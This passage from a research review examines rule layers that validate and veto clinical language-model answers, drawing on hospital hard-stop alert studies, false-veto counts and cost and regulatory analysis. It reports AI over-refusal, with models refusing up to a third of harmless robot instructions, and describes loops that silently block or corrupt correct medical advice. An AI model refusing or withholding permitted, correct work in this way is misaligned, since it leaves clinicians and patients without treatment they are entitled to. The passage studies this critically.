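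The number of rules needed is another limit. To score omissions in 100 cases, Wu and colleagues needed physicians' ratings of 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Only some of these were necessary, and deciding which took expert judgment about the individual patient. Many of the omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, such as telling a patient with a urinary infection when to come back. A rule requiring such advice in every answer is easy to write, but a model can easily satisfy it with a stock sentence that doesn't mention the warning signs that matter for the patient.

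A computable guideline could supply completeness rules in bulk, but these might not cover every recommendation. Gupta and colleagues ran their guideline program on 20 written descriptions of patients with suspected or confirmed pancreatic cancer. It produced 59 of the 77 recommendations that were due, and 7 that weren't. A validator that relied on this program to find omissions would have missed the absence of any of the other 18. Seven of those 18 were the same recommendation, to offer further scans or a tissue sample if the diagnosis is still unclear, which the program missed for every patient who was due it. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the program's errors to missing or superfluous patient facts, so extraction errors limit completeness rules too.

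### Rules written by language models

Turning guidelines into code by hand is slow, and several teams now have language models do it, a process called autoformalization. If the model makes a mistake, the validator will enforce it on every patient.

Xie and Du used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write rules from the SGLT2 guidelines, and an expert on the team compared 565 of them with the original text. About 80% were correct. The paper counts 111 faulty rules and sorts nearly all of them into four groups:

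| What went wrong | Rules | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The rule lost a condition that was clear from the context | 63 | It applies to too many patients |
| The rule named the wrong drug or failed to identify it | 23 | It checks the wrong treatment or none |
| A condition was invented, left out or reversed | 14 | It applies to the wrong patients |
| The advice had the wrong strength or direction | 9 | "Consider" becomes "recommend" |

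Whether a fault in a rule leads to a missed error depends partly on the type of rule. A rule that approves a drug too widely passes bad answers, such as a diabetes drug for a patient without confirmed diabetes, while a rule that forbids a drug too widely blocks good ones.

A newer model did not do better on a harder text. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 translate two NICE cancer guidelines, one on pancreatic cancer and one on lung cancer. The lung-cancer guideline is the better test of how the method handles new material, because all the worked examples given to the model came from the other one. Three clinicians rated an average of 54.8% of the lung-cancer translations as fully correct. Many of the others were usable but incomplete. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". A rule that requires a CT scan instead of an urgent CT scan will pass an answer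 that recommends a scan next month. Every rule the model wrote was valid code that ran without contradictions, so no automatic check of the program itself would have found these faults.

In *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, Kim and Wang (2025) had three models turn the criteria for four mood disorders into logic programs and ran the programs on 30 patient profiles. GPT-4o's program got 22 diagnoses right, Llama 3.2's got 9 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's got 8. GPT-4o's final rules used only the patient's history, because the diagnostic manual uses the phrase "history of" for certain episodes. Gemini's program used only current symptoms and sometimes diagnosed two disorders that exclude each other. After an expert corrected GPT-4o's program, it got all 30 right, although the correct answers came from a program that Kim and Wang had written and checked against the manual.

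These models date from 2024, and current ones would surely write better programs. Kim and Wang also asked each model to diagnose the patients without a program. For the first 10 patients, the direct answers were right 7 to 9 times and the programs 2 to 7 times, so a poor set of rules can be less accurate than the model that wrote it.

A round trip is one way to check a translation without an expert. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A program then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed, by an automatic measure. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software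 Requirements* (2026) applies a similar test to software requirements and reports that researchers in that field rarely examine the translation step.

*FormalRx* (2026) describes an error that the round-trip test misses. Suppose the first translation of "offer an urgent CT scan" into logic drops the word "urgent". The English version made from it reads "offer a CT scan", and the second logical version also omits "urgent". The two logical versions are equivalent, so the faulty rule passes. The test finds unstable translations, but it can't detect a detail lost in the first step, so someone still has to compare the rule with the guideline. Lu and colleagues drafted their rule code with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then tested it on examples from the guidelines and reviewed it by hand before the experiments.

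### What a proof guarantees

If the checking program works correctly, a pass guarantees that the facts the system extracted violate none of the coded rules. It does not guarantee that those facts are true or complete, that the rules match the guideline, or that the guideline suits the patient. For the woman on warfarin, a program could correctly prove that recommending ibuprofen is consistent with every rule, and she might still have a serious bleed.

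Li and colleagues prove that every answer CPUNeSy certifies follows from the accepted facts and rules, if the checks on both the sources and the reasoning steps are reliable. They say they haven't shown that the source checks are reliable for ordinary language. The proofs by Lyu and colleagues are about R alone, so they hold whatever the facts are. A reply that passes has met four requirements, given the extracted facts. Lyu and colleagues distinguish this from "general clinical safety".

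A proof is still useful because it rules out errors in the reasoning. If a certified answer turns out to be wrong, the investigator only needs to check the facts and the rules.

A hospital can lose this benefit by mixing checked and unchecked answers. When CPUNeSy abstained on a medical calculation, Li and colleagues also tried having the same language model answer without a certificate. This raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 72.5% to 90.1% with one model and from 63.5% to 90.4% with the other. But the uncertified answers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for the certified ones. Li and colleagues recommend labeling certified and uncertified answers differently and showing the evidence behind each, so that a doctor can look up the line about warfarin and see that the patient is taking it again.

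## What harm follows when a rule blocks the right treatment?

Few studies of language-model systems count false vetoes, and none of those discussed so far followed patients who missed a treatment because a validator rejected the right answer. Hospital ordering software offers better evidence. In many hospitals, this software checks doctors' prescriptions against rules about interactions, allergies and doses. Most alerts are soft stops, which a doctor can dismiss by giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order entirely or until someone else approves it.

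### An alert that worked and delayed treatment

Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial of a "nearly hard stop" at two Philadelphia hospitals. The rule concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter.

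The trial randomized 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians. If a clinician in the alert group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, they saw a pop-up message that the order could not be processed. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around the block by stating in the order that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by calling the pharmacist. In the control group, pharmacists phoned the prescriber about the combination, as they had always done.

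| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The alert clearly changed what clinicians ordered. But four patients in the alert group who needed a drug immediately got it late. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first rejected the study because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

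Accounts differ on whether the delays hurt anyone. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm".

Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 50. It is more useful to compare the delays with the number of additional orders the alert stopped. Clinicians in the alert group dropped 111 orders, but would have dropped only about 26 at the control group's rate, so there was one important delay for roughly every 21 additional orders stopped. This ratio is imprecise because it rests on four cases, and it includes only the delays that the monitoring found. The trial measured orders, not bleeding, so nobody can weigh the delays against the bleeds that the alert may have prevented.

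In the trial, a "desired response" meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug, so a patient who urgently needed the drug and went without it would have counted as a success. An evaluation that counts how many violations a validator stopped has the same flaw.

Powers and colleagues (2018) at Yale reviewed 32 studies of hard stops and found mostly good results. Measures of the care process improved in 88% of the studies that reported them, and outcomes improved in 79%. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reverses these percentages and adds that only half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit. Three of the ten studies of users' experience found poor acceptance. Some users avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the alert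 threshold. Such entries would also cause errors in a symbolic layer.

Following an alert can also harm patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found mostly benefits, but it also reported that surgical infections rose after one hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### How often clinicians overrule alerts

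Clinicians often override soft stops, the alerts that let them proceed anyway. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ), cites an analysis of 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. Between 29% and 100% of these overrides were appropriate, depending largely on the type of alert. Common reasons for overriding included that the patient had tolerated the drug before, the benefit outweighed the risk, there was no reasonable alternative, or the alert was wrong.

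Most research reports only the first of those two ranges. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only three that reported whether the overrides were appropriate. An override rate alone doesn't show whether the rule was bad or the doctor was careless, and an override may not even mean that the doctor disagreed with the alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about blood pressure in kidney disease, most often because they wanted to measure the pressure again.

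*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analyzed all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at one large Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug matched the one in the patient's allergy record in only 9.7% of alerts; the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

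If these alerts had been hard stops, the hospital's software would have blocked about 275 orders a day that prescribers went ahead with. Most of those orders were probably fine, but the figures don't prove it. A record that a patient received a drug doesn't show that the patient tolerated it, and Masud and colleagues suspect that many prescribers dismiss alerts by reflex. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often pick a meaningless reason to get past an alert.

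### Why good care can break a rule

Allergy records are often wrong or too broad. Nausea, which is usually a side effect and not an allergy, was the recorded reaction in 16% of the overridden alerts in Alabama. A validator that treats every entry as a true allergy will keep rejecting the best antibiotic for some patients. AHRQ describes two studies in which hospitals removed or changed unsuitable alerts about penicillin-type antibiotics. Prescribing became safer, and severe allergic reactions did not increase.

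A rule can also block a drug that a patient with several diseases needs. The Philadelphia alert made an exception for *Pneumocystis* because someone with HIV who takes warfarin may still need the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at its two hospitals received both drugs, sometimes with good reason. The rule's designers had anticipated only one exception, and any other required a phone call.

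Conflicting guidelines can also cause a validator to reject every option. Xie and Du found opposite rules on SGLT2 inhibitors for people on dialysis. If a validator enforces both, it will reject drafts that continue the drug and drafts that stop it. The system will then abstain for every such patient, however good the model is and however often it tries again.

Rules usually stay the same when a patient enters palliative care, even though the aim of treatment changes. A limit on the daily dose of morphine protects most patients, but someone dying of cancer who has taken opioids for months may need much more. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, includes opioids in palliative care among requests that seem dangerous but are medically appropriate. It tests whether models overreact to alarming words, which is a simpler mistake than applying a dose limit to the wrong patient.

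Doctors may also legally prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a use that the regulator hasn't approved. Rules taken only from official drug labels will reject such a prescription even when specialists accept it. The problem is common in cancer care, where a molecular tumor board (a group of specialists) looks for drugs that might work against a tumor's particular mutations. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests language models as auditors of these recommendations and includes a category for options with partial support, which deserve expert review. Its term for failing to recognize these options is "clinical over-refusal", although this includes approving them without the necessary caveats, which isn't refusal. A validator that returns only pass or violation has no suitable verdict for options with partial support.

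Some blocks come from badly built rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal thoughts. The alert responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list instead of the reason for the admission.

### What changes when the rule blocks a model

The Philadelphia alert blocked a decision that a doctor had already made, whereas a validator blocks a language model's suggestion and the doctor can still prescribe the treatment. A false veto therefore does little harm when the doctor knows what the patient needs. Because of this difference, the rate of treatment delays in the trial can't be applied to language models.

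The doctor in Philadelphia was also better off because the pop-up showed which order the software had blocked, and the doctor could call someone about it. In a validate-and-regenerate loop, the clinician may see only the draft that passed. Suppose a doctor asks how to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia in a man with HIV who takes warfarin. The model suggests trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with extra blood tests, the software rejects this under a rule against combining the drug with warfarin, and the model proposes a less effective drug. The answer reads like any other, so the doctor has no reason to ask about the first suggestion, and doctors who consult the model because they are unsure are the most likely to be misled.

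Some evidence suggests that people are less likely to use options they don't see. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* covers a few studies in which hospitals removed a laboratory test or other order from the ordering menu. Use and spending fell in all of them. The hospitals counted this as success because they wanted fewer tests, but a rule that hides a good treatment could reduce its use just as effectively.

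### Correct statements that a loop made worse

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how a loop of checking and rewriting affects correct statements. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim in the answers against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim the checker refuted, up to three times. The checker was a language model rather than a rule engine, but the steps after a rejection are the same.

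The researchers audited all 606 first-round rejections by hand. Only 284 (47%) concerned claims that contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 claims agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. Many rejections were repeats, and the 235 came down to 75 separate claims:

| What the loop did to a correct claim | Claims |
|---|---|
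| Rewrote it, and it stayed correct | 18 |
| Weakened it | 17 |
| Turned it into an error | 15 |
| Kept it unchanged | 12 |
| Was still rejecting it at the end | 8 |
| Varied from run to run | 5 |

One correct claim in five became wrong because the checker flagged it. Weakening a correct claim is less dangerous, but it gives a vaguer answer to a doctor who needs a definite threshold or a clear recommendation.

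The loop still did more good than harm. Masimov and colleagues found genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, though rewriting had introduced 35% of those errors. The 1.7% covers only claims the checker still refuted at the end. A blind review of accepted claims suggested that about 3% of them were also wrong, which would add several hundred errors across the experiment's 1,920 answers. A better checker would probably do less damage, since a stronger model reviewed the 235 false rejections and did not confirm about half of them.

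### False vetoes by a rule layer

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of false vetoes by actual rules. The study tested six language models as agents that could read and write records through software tools. The agents had to document who knew about an urgent finding, prepare material for a tumor board, or update the status of a follow-up scan. All the patients were synthetic. Before the software saved an entry, eleven rules checked it for problems such as citing a report that didn't exist or was out of date. In a third arm, a language model also reviewed whatever passed the rules. A separate program compared every action, including the blocked ones, with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on.

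| | No rules | Rules | Rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a severe error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Blocked actions | 0 | 196 | 595 |
| Blocked actions that were correct | – | 125 (64%) | 404 (68%) |

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 36% of rejections were false vetoes. Here nearly two thirds were, and with the rules alone, severe errors fell by too little to distinguish from chance. Half of the 125 false vetoes occurred because the software was designed to reject an agent's claim about the status of a task by default if nobody had written a rule for that type of claim.

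The share of blocked actions that were correct also depended heavily on the agent. The rules blocked 35 actions by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which made the fewest severe errors, and 31 of those actions were correct. For Gemma-4-31B, 4 of the 15 blocked actions were correct. A better model makes fewer errors for the rules to catch, so false vetoes can become a larger share of rejections as models improve, even if the rules stay the same.

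These vetoes did not detectably reduce the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly, because an agent could revise a blocked entry and try again. But a count of severe errors can miss the harm caused by a wrong veto. In one case, an outside letter named the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung, and the safeguards wrongly blocked an agent running on MiniMax M3 four times when it tried to save a summary. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without saving the summary. The attempt counts as free of severe errors, although the next doctor would have found no summary in the record.

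Rejecting answers can be especially harmful when the right answer is unusual. In *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for diagnosing rare diseases, a language model judged the system's top diagnosis for 1,108 patients using evidence that a program had computed. It refuted the diagnosis in 12.6% of cases, about 140 patients, and 12.1% of the refuted diagnoses were correct. Vetoing every refuted diagnosis would therefore have removed the right one for about 17 patients. The model's verdicts were still informative, since 51.4% of the diagnoses it confirmed were correct. *CausalOdyssey* recommends that clinicians respond to a refutation by trusting the diagnosis less and considering more alternatives, which they can do only if the system still shows them the refuted diagnosis.

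Small tests can make false vetoes look rarer than they are. The guideline check by Shueh and colleagues wrongly flagged none of 20 supported claims, but a check that wrongly flags 14% of supported claims in the long run would get the same result in about 5% of such tests.

### Models that refuse or abstain on their own

A model can also withhold a good answer without any rule layer, and how often it does so depends on the task. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 explicitly refused only 0.06% of open-ended medical questions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where models received instructions for a robot that helps patients, 72 models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Newer models have since appeared, but the contrast suggests that a low refusal rate for questions is a poor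 guide to how often a system that takes actions will refuse.

Models also often answer when they should abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions and asked people whether abstaining was then the right response. When the models abstained, the judges agreed 71% of the time, but the models abstained in only 13% of the cases where the judges thought they should. Leaving abstention to the model would therefore avoid many false vetoes but let through a lot of answers that nobody should rely on.

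### What ignored warnings cost

Supporters of hard stops can point to the same override figures. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergic reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. At that rate, even correct warnings protect hardly anyone. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

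Blocking does change behavior where warnings fail. AHRQ describes another randomized trial, in which soft stops against prescribing certain drugs with warfarin had no effect. Four studies in the Yale review compared hard and soft stops directly. Three favored hard stops and one found no difference, but none compared how many patients came to harm. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, recommends hard stops for the most serious grades of interaction and allergy.

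The argument for a veto is strongest for orders that are almost never right. Injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid is usually fatal, and no patient needs it, so a rule against it could prevent deaths with practically no false vetoes. It is harder to know which other orders belong in this group. The researchers thought warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was a good candidate, and the ethics board thought it so obvious that it doubted the need for a trial. After the trial, the hospitals continued to rely on a phone call from a pharmacist to find out whether the patient was an exception.

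## When is it worth letting a rule block, given the cost?

A rule should be allowed to block if blocking prevents more harm than it causes, and if the benefit justifies the waiting time, computing and expert work. Waiting time and computing should be the easiest to measure, but the figures usually cited for them come from measurements of something else.

### What the 2 to 88 seconds measured

Gorenshtein and colleagues report that iterative validation takes 2 to 88 seconds per query. In one passage they attribute this range to the imaging-report system by Prenosil and colleagues, but their table of studies lists the 88 seconds under a different system, which an eye hospital tested on 20 cases.

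The details in that row match Wang (2025), *An Explainable AI Framework for Corneal Imaging Interpretation and Refractive Surgery Decision*. The system reads a multi-page report of measurements from one eye, estimates the probability of keratoconus (a disease that thins and distorts the cornea), and uses language models to write one summary for the doctor and another for the patient. The 88 seconds covers extracting and standardizing the report's data. The whole process averaged 95 seconds, so the rules probably added very little time.

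The only other delay in the table is 1.7 seconds, for a query to a large knowledge graph. The range probably comes from rounding the two delays to 2 and 88 seconds. If so, neither figure measures how long it takes to check an answer and redo it. The hundredfold increase in cost that the review reports has a similar problem, since it most likely compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 inside *NSSC*.

### The price of a check

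Applying rules to coded facts takes almost no computation. In the system by Lu and colleagues, rules choose the treatment path without calling a language model, so a case needs 2.0 model calls on average. MedAgents, in which several copies of a model discuss the case, needs 20.7 and was about equally accurate on the same test (69.4% against 69.7% with one of the models). But Lu and colleagues' system delegates some of the model's work to rules, whereas a validator adds work because the facts have to be extracted from each draft.

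Nobody seems to have published the delay and price of that step alone for a current model. The closest figure is the 14 seconds per conversation in the mental-health study by Lyu and colleagues, but their model was old. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives a rough idea of the price from a different task, finding identifying details in 49 clinical notes. Claude Opus 4.8 took 6.8 minutes and cost $2.14, or about 8 seconds and 4.4 cents per note. Two local tools finished the set in 3.5 and 27 seconds with no fee. The cheapest language model cost less than a tenth of a cent per note but took over an hour for the set because the service kept returning errors.

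Suppose that extracting facts from a draft costs the same as Claude's work on a note. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the validator rejects 12.5% of drafts, so three rounds require about 1,141 drafts, each with its own extraction. The extractions cost about $50, or five cents per patient, and the 141 extra drafts add a little more. Validation delays most patients' answers by 8 seconds. If writing a draft also takes 8 seconds, an answer that passes on the third attempt is delayed by about 40 seconds.

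Designers can limit how many times a system tries to repair an answer. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by querying a medical database and allows one repair. Programmed checks run first, and then a model from a different company decides whether to accept the answer, request a repair or abstain. If the second attempt fails, or if the checking model is unavailable, the system abstains. This is cautious, but an outage at the second company would leave doctors without answers.

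More checks don't necessarily make a system more able to block an answer. *A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* describes the liver-disease system that couldn't interpret "liver gunk". The system checks its retrieved evidence in up to three rounds. In each round, two models vote three times each on whether the evidence is sufficient, for a maximum of 18 votes. If the evidence still falls short, the system answers from the model's own knowledge and adds a warning.

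Abstentions can be a far greater burden than computing. In the test with 500 harmless prompts, Lyu and colleagues' layer blocked 80 replies, 56 of them only because it treated unknown facts as dangerous. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person instead would have required 431 reviews, or about 36 hours of work at five minutes each.

### Rules need owners

Gorenshtein and colleagues write that Prenosil's system required 18 months of expert effort, but they don't explain whether one expert worked for 18 months or the project lasted that long. In the same sentence, they report the system's accuracy as 99.5%, a figure that belongs to Tan's sleep apnea system elsewhere in the review. A hospital should check the 18-month figure with the original team before basing a budget on it.

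Language models can now draft rules quickly, but people still have to check them. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports that three guidelines supported 266 of the 276 rules coded from them. That is better than the results of the translation studies in cancer and diabetes, but a hospital doesn't know in advance which ten rules are unsupported, so someone has to read all 276. Reading them also won't reveal missing rules.

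The radiology study is a reason to test simpler options before coding guidelines. GPT-4o got 51.9% of 347 cases right on its own, 80.1% with ordinary text retrieval and 82.7% with the coded guidelines, so the coding gained only about nine more correct cases than retrieval. Both methods only add context, so the comparison doesn't show what a veto would have added.

Coded guidelines also need regular updates, because outdated rules let errors through. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues point out that some US cancer guidelines change several times a year. They propose that hospitals share coded guidelines as packages with fixed version numbers, so each hospital doesn't have to write its own. Before adopting a new version, a hospital would run it on past patients and count how often it wrongly refuses or wrongly permits a treatment. The plan is sensible, but Zheng and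 colleagues haven't built the system.

Each rule should list its source, version, review date and the name of whoever approved it. If the review date passes, it would be reasonable for the rule to keep warning but stop blocking until someone reviews it again.

Systems differ in who approves their rules. *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model* describes a committee of senior clinicians and pharmacists that reviews additions to the system's knowledge. The committee looks at new guidelines. It also looks at questions that patients often ask and the system can't answer, which is a good way to find gaps. In the mental-health study, the two approvers were doctoral trainees. They disagreed on 53 of the 94 reference messages, and in 52 of these the more experienced trainee's label stood. Lyu and colleagues warn against reading the rules as broadly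 agreed clinical judgment.

Settings outside the rules need approval too. Treating unknown facts as dangerous, for example, began as a programmer's default. Lyu and colleagues measured how much blocking it caused, then gave the two trainees three options. Both chose to keep it, and one confirmed this in writing two months later.

### When blocking does less harm than releasing

Let p be the probability that a flagged output is truly harmful. Let H be the harm of releasing a harmful output and D the harm of blocking a right one. If the system releases every flagged output, the average harm is pH. If it blocks them all, the average harm is (1 − p)D. Blocking is therefore better when

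pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as H/D > (1 − p)/p

The fraction on the right is the number of false vetoes for each correct one. In the invented example, the validator rejects 80 wrong drafts and 45 right ones, so p is 0.64. H then has to exceed 0.56 D, so blocking is worthwhile even if a wrong block does somewhat more harm than a wrong release. If p were 0.05, there would be 19 false vetoes for each correct one, and H would have to exceed 19 D.

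Several studies discussed earlier give enough detail for the same calculation:

| What the check flagged | Correct flags | False flags | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about heart guidelines (Masimov and colleagues) | 284 | 322 | 1.1 D |
| Radiology agents' actions (Eminovic and colleagues) | 71 | 125 | 1.8 D |
| Replies without a crisis number (Lyu and colleagues) | 11 | 39 | 3.5 D |
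| Actions by the best radiology agent (Eminovic and colleagues) | 4 | 31 | 7.8 D |

These thresholds are probably too low, because the table treats a flag as correct if the output was wrong or broke a rule, and many such outputs would have harmed nobody. Some thresholds are also imprecise. The crisis-number check had 50 flags, so the 95% interval for its threshold runs from about 1.8 D to 6.8 D.

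The threshold also changes with the model. Suppose a better model gets 1% of drafts wrong instead of 10%, while the validator still rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. H then has to exceed 6.2 D. If the model gets one draft in 300 wrong, H has to exceed about 19 D. A rule that is worth letting block one model's drafts may therefore not be worth it for the next model, so a hospital should estimate p again after each upgrade.

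H and D are harder to estimate than p, and people will disagree about them. But designers can often reduce D. A patient may miss a treatment if the software hides a wrongly rejected suggestion, but the doctor loses only a few seconds if they can see it and restore it with a click. The mental-health layer replaces the whole reply when a crisis number is missing. Adding the number instead would help someone in danger just as much and barely affect everyone else, so it would be worth doing even at a low p. It would not be enough if the rest of the reply were harmful.

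### Block, warn or inform

A warning is often the better alternative to a block, which changes the calculation. Let u be the share of correct warnings that clinicians ignore, and assume for simplicity that they recognize every false warning. Warnings then leave an average harm of puH, so blocking is better only when

puH > (1 − p)D

With p = 0.64 and u = 0.1, H has to exceed 5.6 D, ten times the earlier threshold. If clinicians ignore nearly every warning, u is close to 1 and the threshold falls back to 0.56 D. This supports hard stops where warnings have failed. But clinicians often ignore warnings because most of them are false, and in that case p is low and a block would do a lot of damage.

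Improving a rule may help more than strengthening its response. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 randomized trial in intensive care, in which alerts tailored to the patient's circumstances reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. Clinicians overrode about 90% of untailored alerts. A more specific rule raises p, so it can justify a stronger response.

Rules from earlier examples might be sorted like this. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured p for most of them:

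| Rule | Likely p | Cost of a wrong block | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never inject vincristine into the spinal fluid | Close to 1 | Practically none | Block |
| A translated report must name the same drugs as the original | High | Someone compares the texts | Block |
| At most 50 mg of drug A a day if kidney function is poor | Moderate | Occasionally, an urgent treatment | Block, with a visible override |
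| Avoid drugs related to one on the allergy list | Low | Often the best antibiotic | Warn if the recorded reaction was severe |
| Try metformin before other diabetes drugs | Low | A treatment that suits the patient | Inform |

Zheng and colleagues make a similar distinction between hard contraindications and soft norms. Their example of a hard contraindication is giving the drug cetuximab for advanced bowel cancer with certain KRAS mutations. If a model suggests this, their proposed system withdraws the recommendation, warns the doctor what was suggested and why it was withdrawn, and records the event. A clinician could override a soft norm by giving a reason and signing it.

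Whether a rule should block depends on how reliable the check is as well as how important the rule is. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system that checks the tables in clinical-trial reports. A program can decide that a percentage doesn't match its denominator. When a check requires a language model's interpretation, such as whether a footnote follows the planned analysis, the model can only propose the item for review, and a programmed check or a person decides. By the same logic, a hospital could let a rule block when its facts come from coded laboratory results, and only warn when a model extracted them from a note.

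### Saving the loop for high-risk cases

Gorenshtein and colleagues suggest using cheaper patterns for routine work and reserving iterative validation for cases that are high-risk, ambiguous or especially consequential. In their formula, the system chooses the safest of the four patterns that fits the budget:

maximize Safety(pattern), subject to Cost(pattern) ≤ C(R(x))

Here R(x) is the clinical risk of case x, and C is the amount the hospital is willing to spend at that level of risk.

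One objection is that the system has to judge the risk R(x) before the check runs. In the case of the feverish, confused 78-year-old, the model mistakes sepsis for a bladder infection. If the same model also sorts cases by risk, it will probably classify this one as routine and skip the check that could have caught the mistake.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the sorting is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are serious cases. A model with the same error rates as the best one in Cortico's MedSafe-Dx test would send 98 serious and 249 benign cases to the loop. The other 653 patients, including two serious cases, would skip it, which saves about $33 at five cents per patient. But sorting takes one model call per patient, which costs $44 at 4.4 cents per call. A cheaper model could reduce that cost, though it might miss more of the serious cases.

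At these prices, money is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. Variation in H between patients is a better reason to treat cases differently. The validator can check every answer and respond more strongly where a mistake would be more dangerous. It can also estimate the danger partly from the draft answer, rather than from the question alone. A question about a skin condition may look routine until the model recommends methotrexate, which a simple search for high-risk drug names would detect. This wouldn't help with omissions, which still need completeness rules.

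### Responsibility for advice that nobody saw

When a rule blocks the model's first suggestion before the doctor sees it, the doctor can't later explain why it was rejected, as they could if they had dismissed a warning. The doctor remains responsible for the treatment, even though the people who wrote, approved and installed the rule had more control over what happened.

Lyu and colleagues suggest a practical way to divide the work after a disputed verdict. If the layer used a wrong fact, the developers fix the extraction. If a rule applied where the clinicians didn't intend it to, the clinicians revise it. If the facts were right and the rule applied as intended, the layer worked as designed, and any complaint is about the policy itself. This scheme doesn't settle who is legally liable. They also note that no study has tested whether such records help an independent auditor find mistakes.

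Zheng and colleagues want the records to distinguish justified overrides from system failures. They define a failure as a dangerous recommendation that a hard rule should have blocked, or an override without an authorized signature and a reason. This definition omits false vetoes that nobody overrides because nobody knows about them. A log should therefore keep the rejected draft, the facts and rule behind the rejection, and what the doctor saw. Someone also has to review a sample of the rejections so that the hospital can learn its value of p.

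### What US and EU rules ask for

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support health professionals, must not analyze medical images, and must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A chatbot for patients falls outside this exemption, and so would a system like Wang's that analyzes maps of the cornea.

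A readable rule helps meet the condition about independent review, because a doctor can compare it with the guideline and the patient's results. A silent veto makes that condition harder to meet, because a doctor who can't see the rejected treatment can't assess why the software preferred another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on such software in January 2026. The agency now generally intends not to enforce the device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the other conditions are met. That could matter for a validator whose rules leave only one acceptable dose.

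A manufacturer of software that the FDA regulates as a device can ask the agency to authorize planned changes in advance, through a Predetermined Change Control Plan, which could cover routine updates to coded guidelines. Zheng and colleagues list these plans and the EU's AI Act among the developments that are making compliance something auditors can check.

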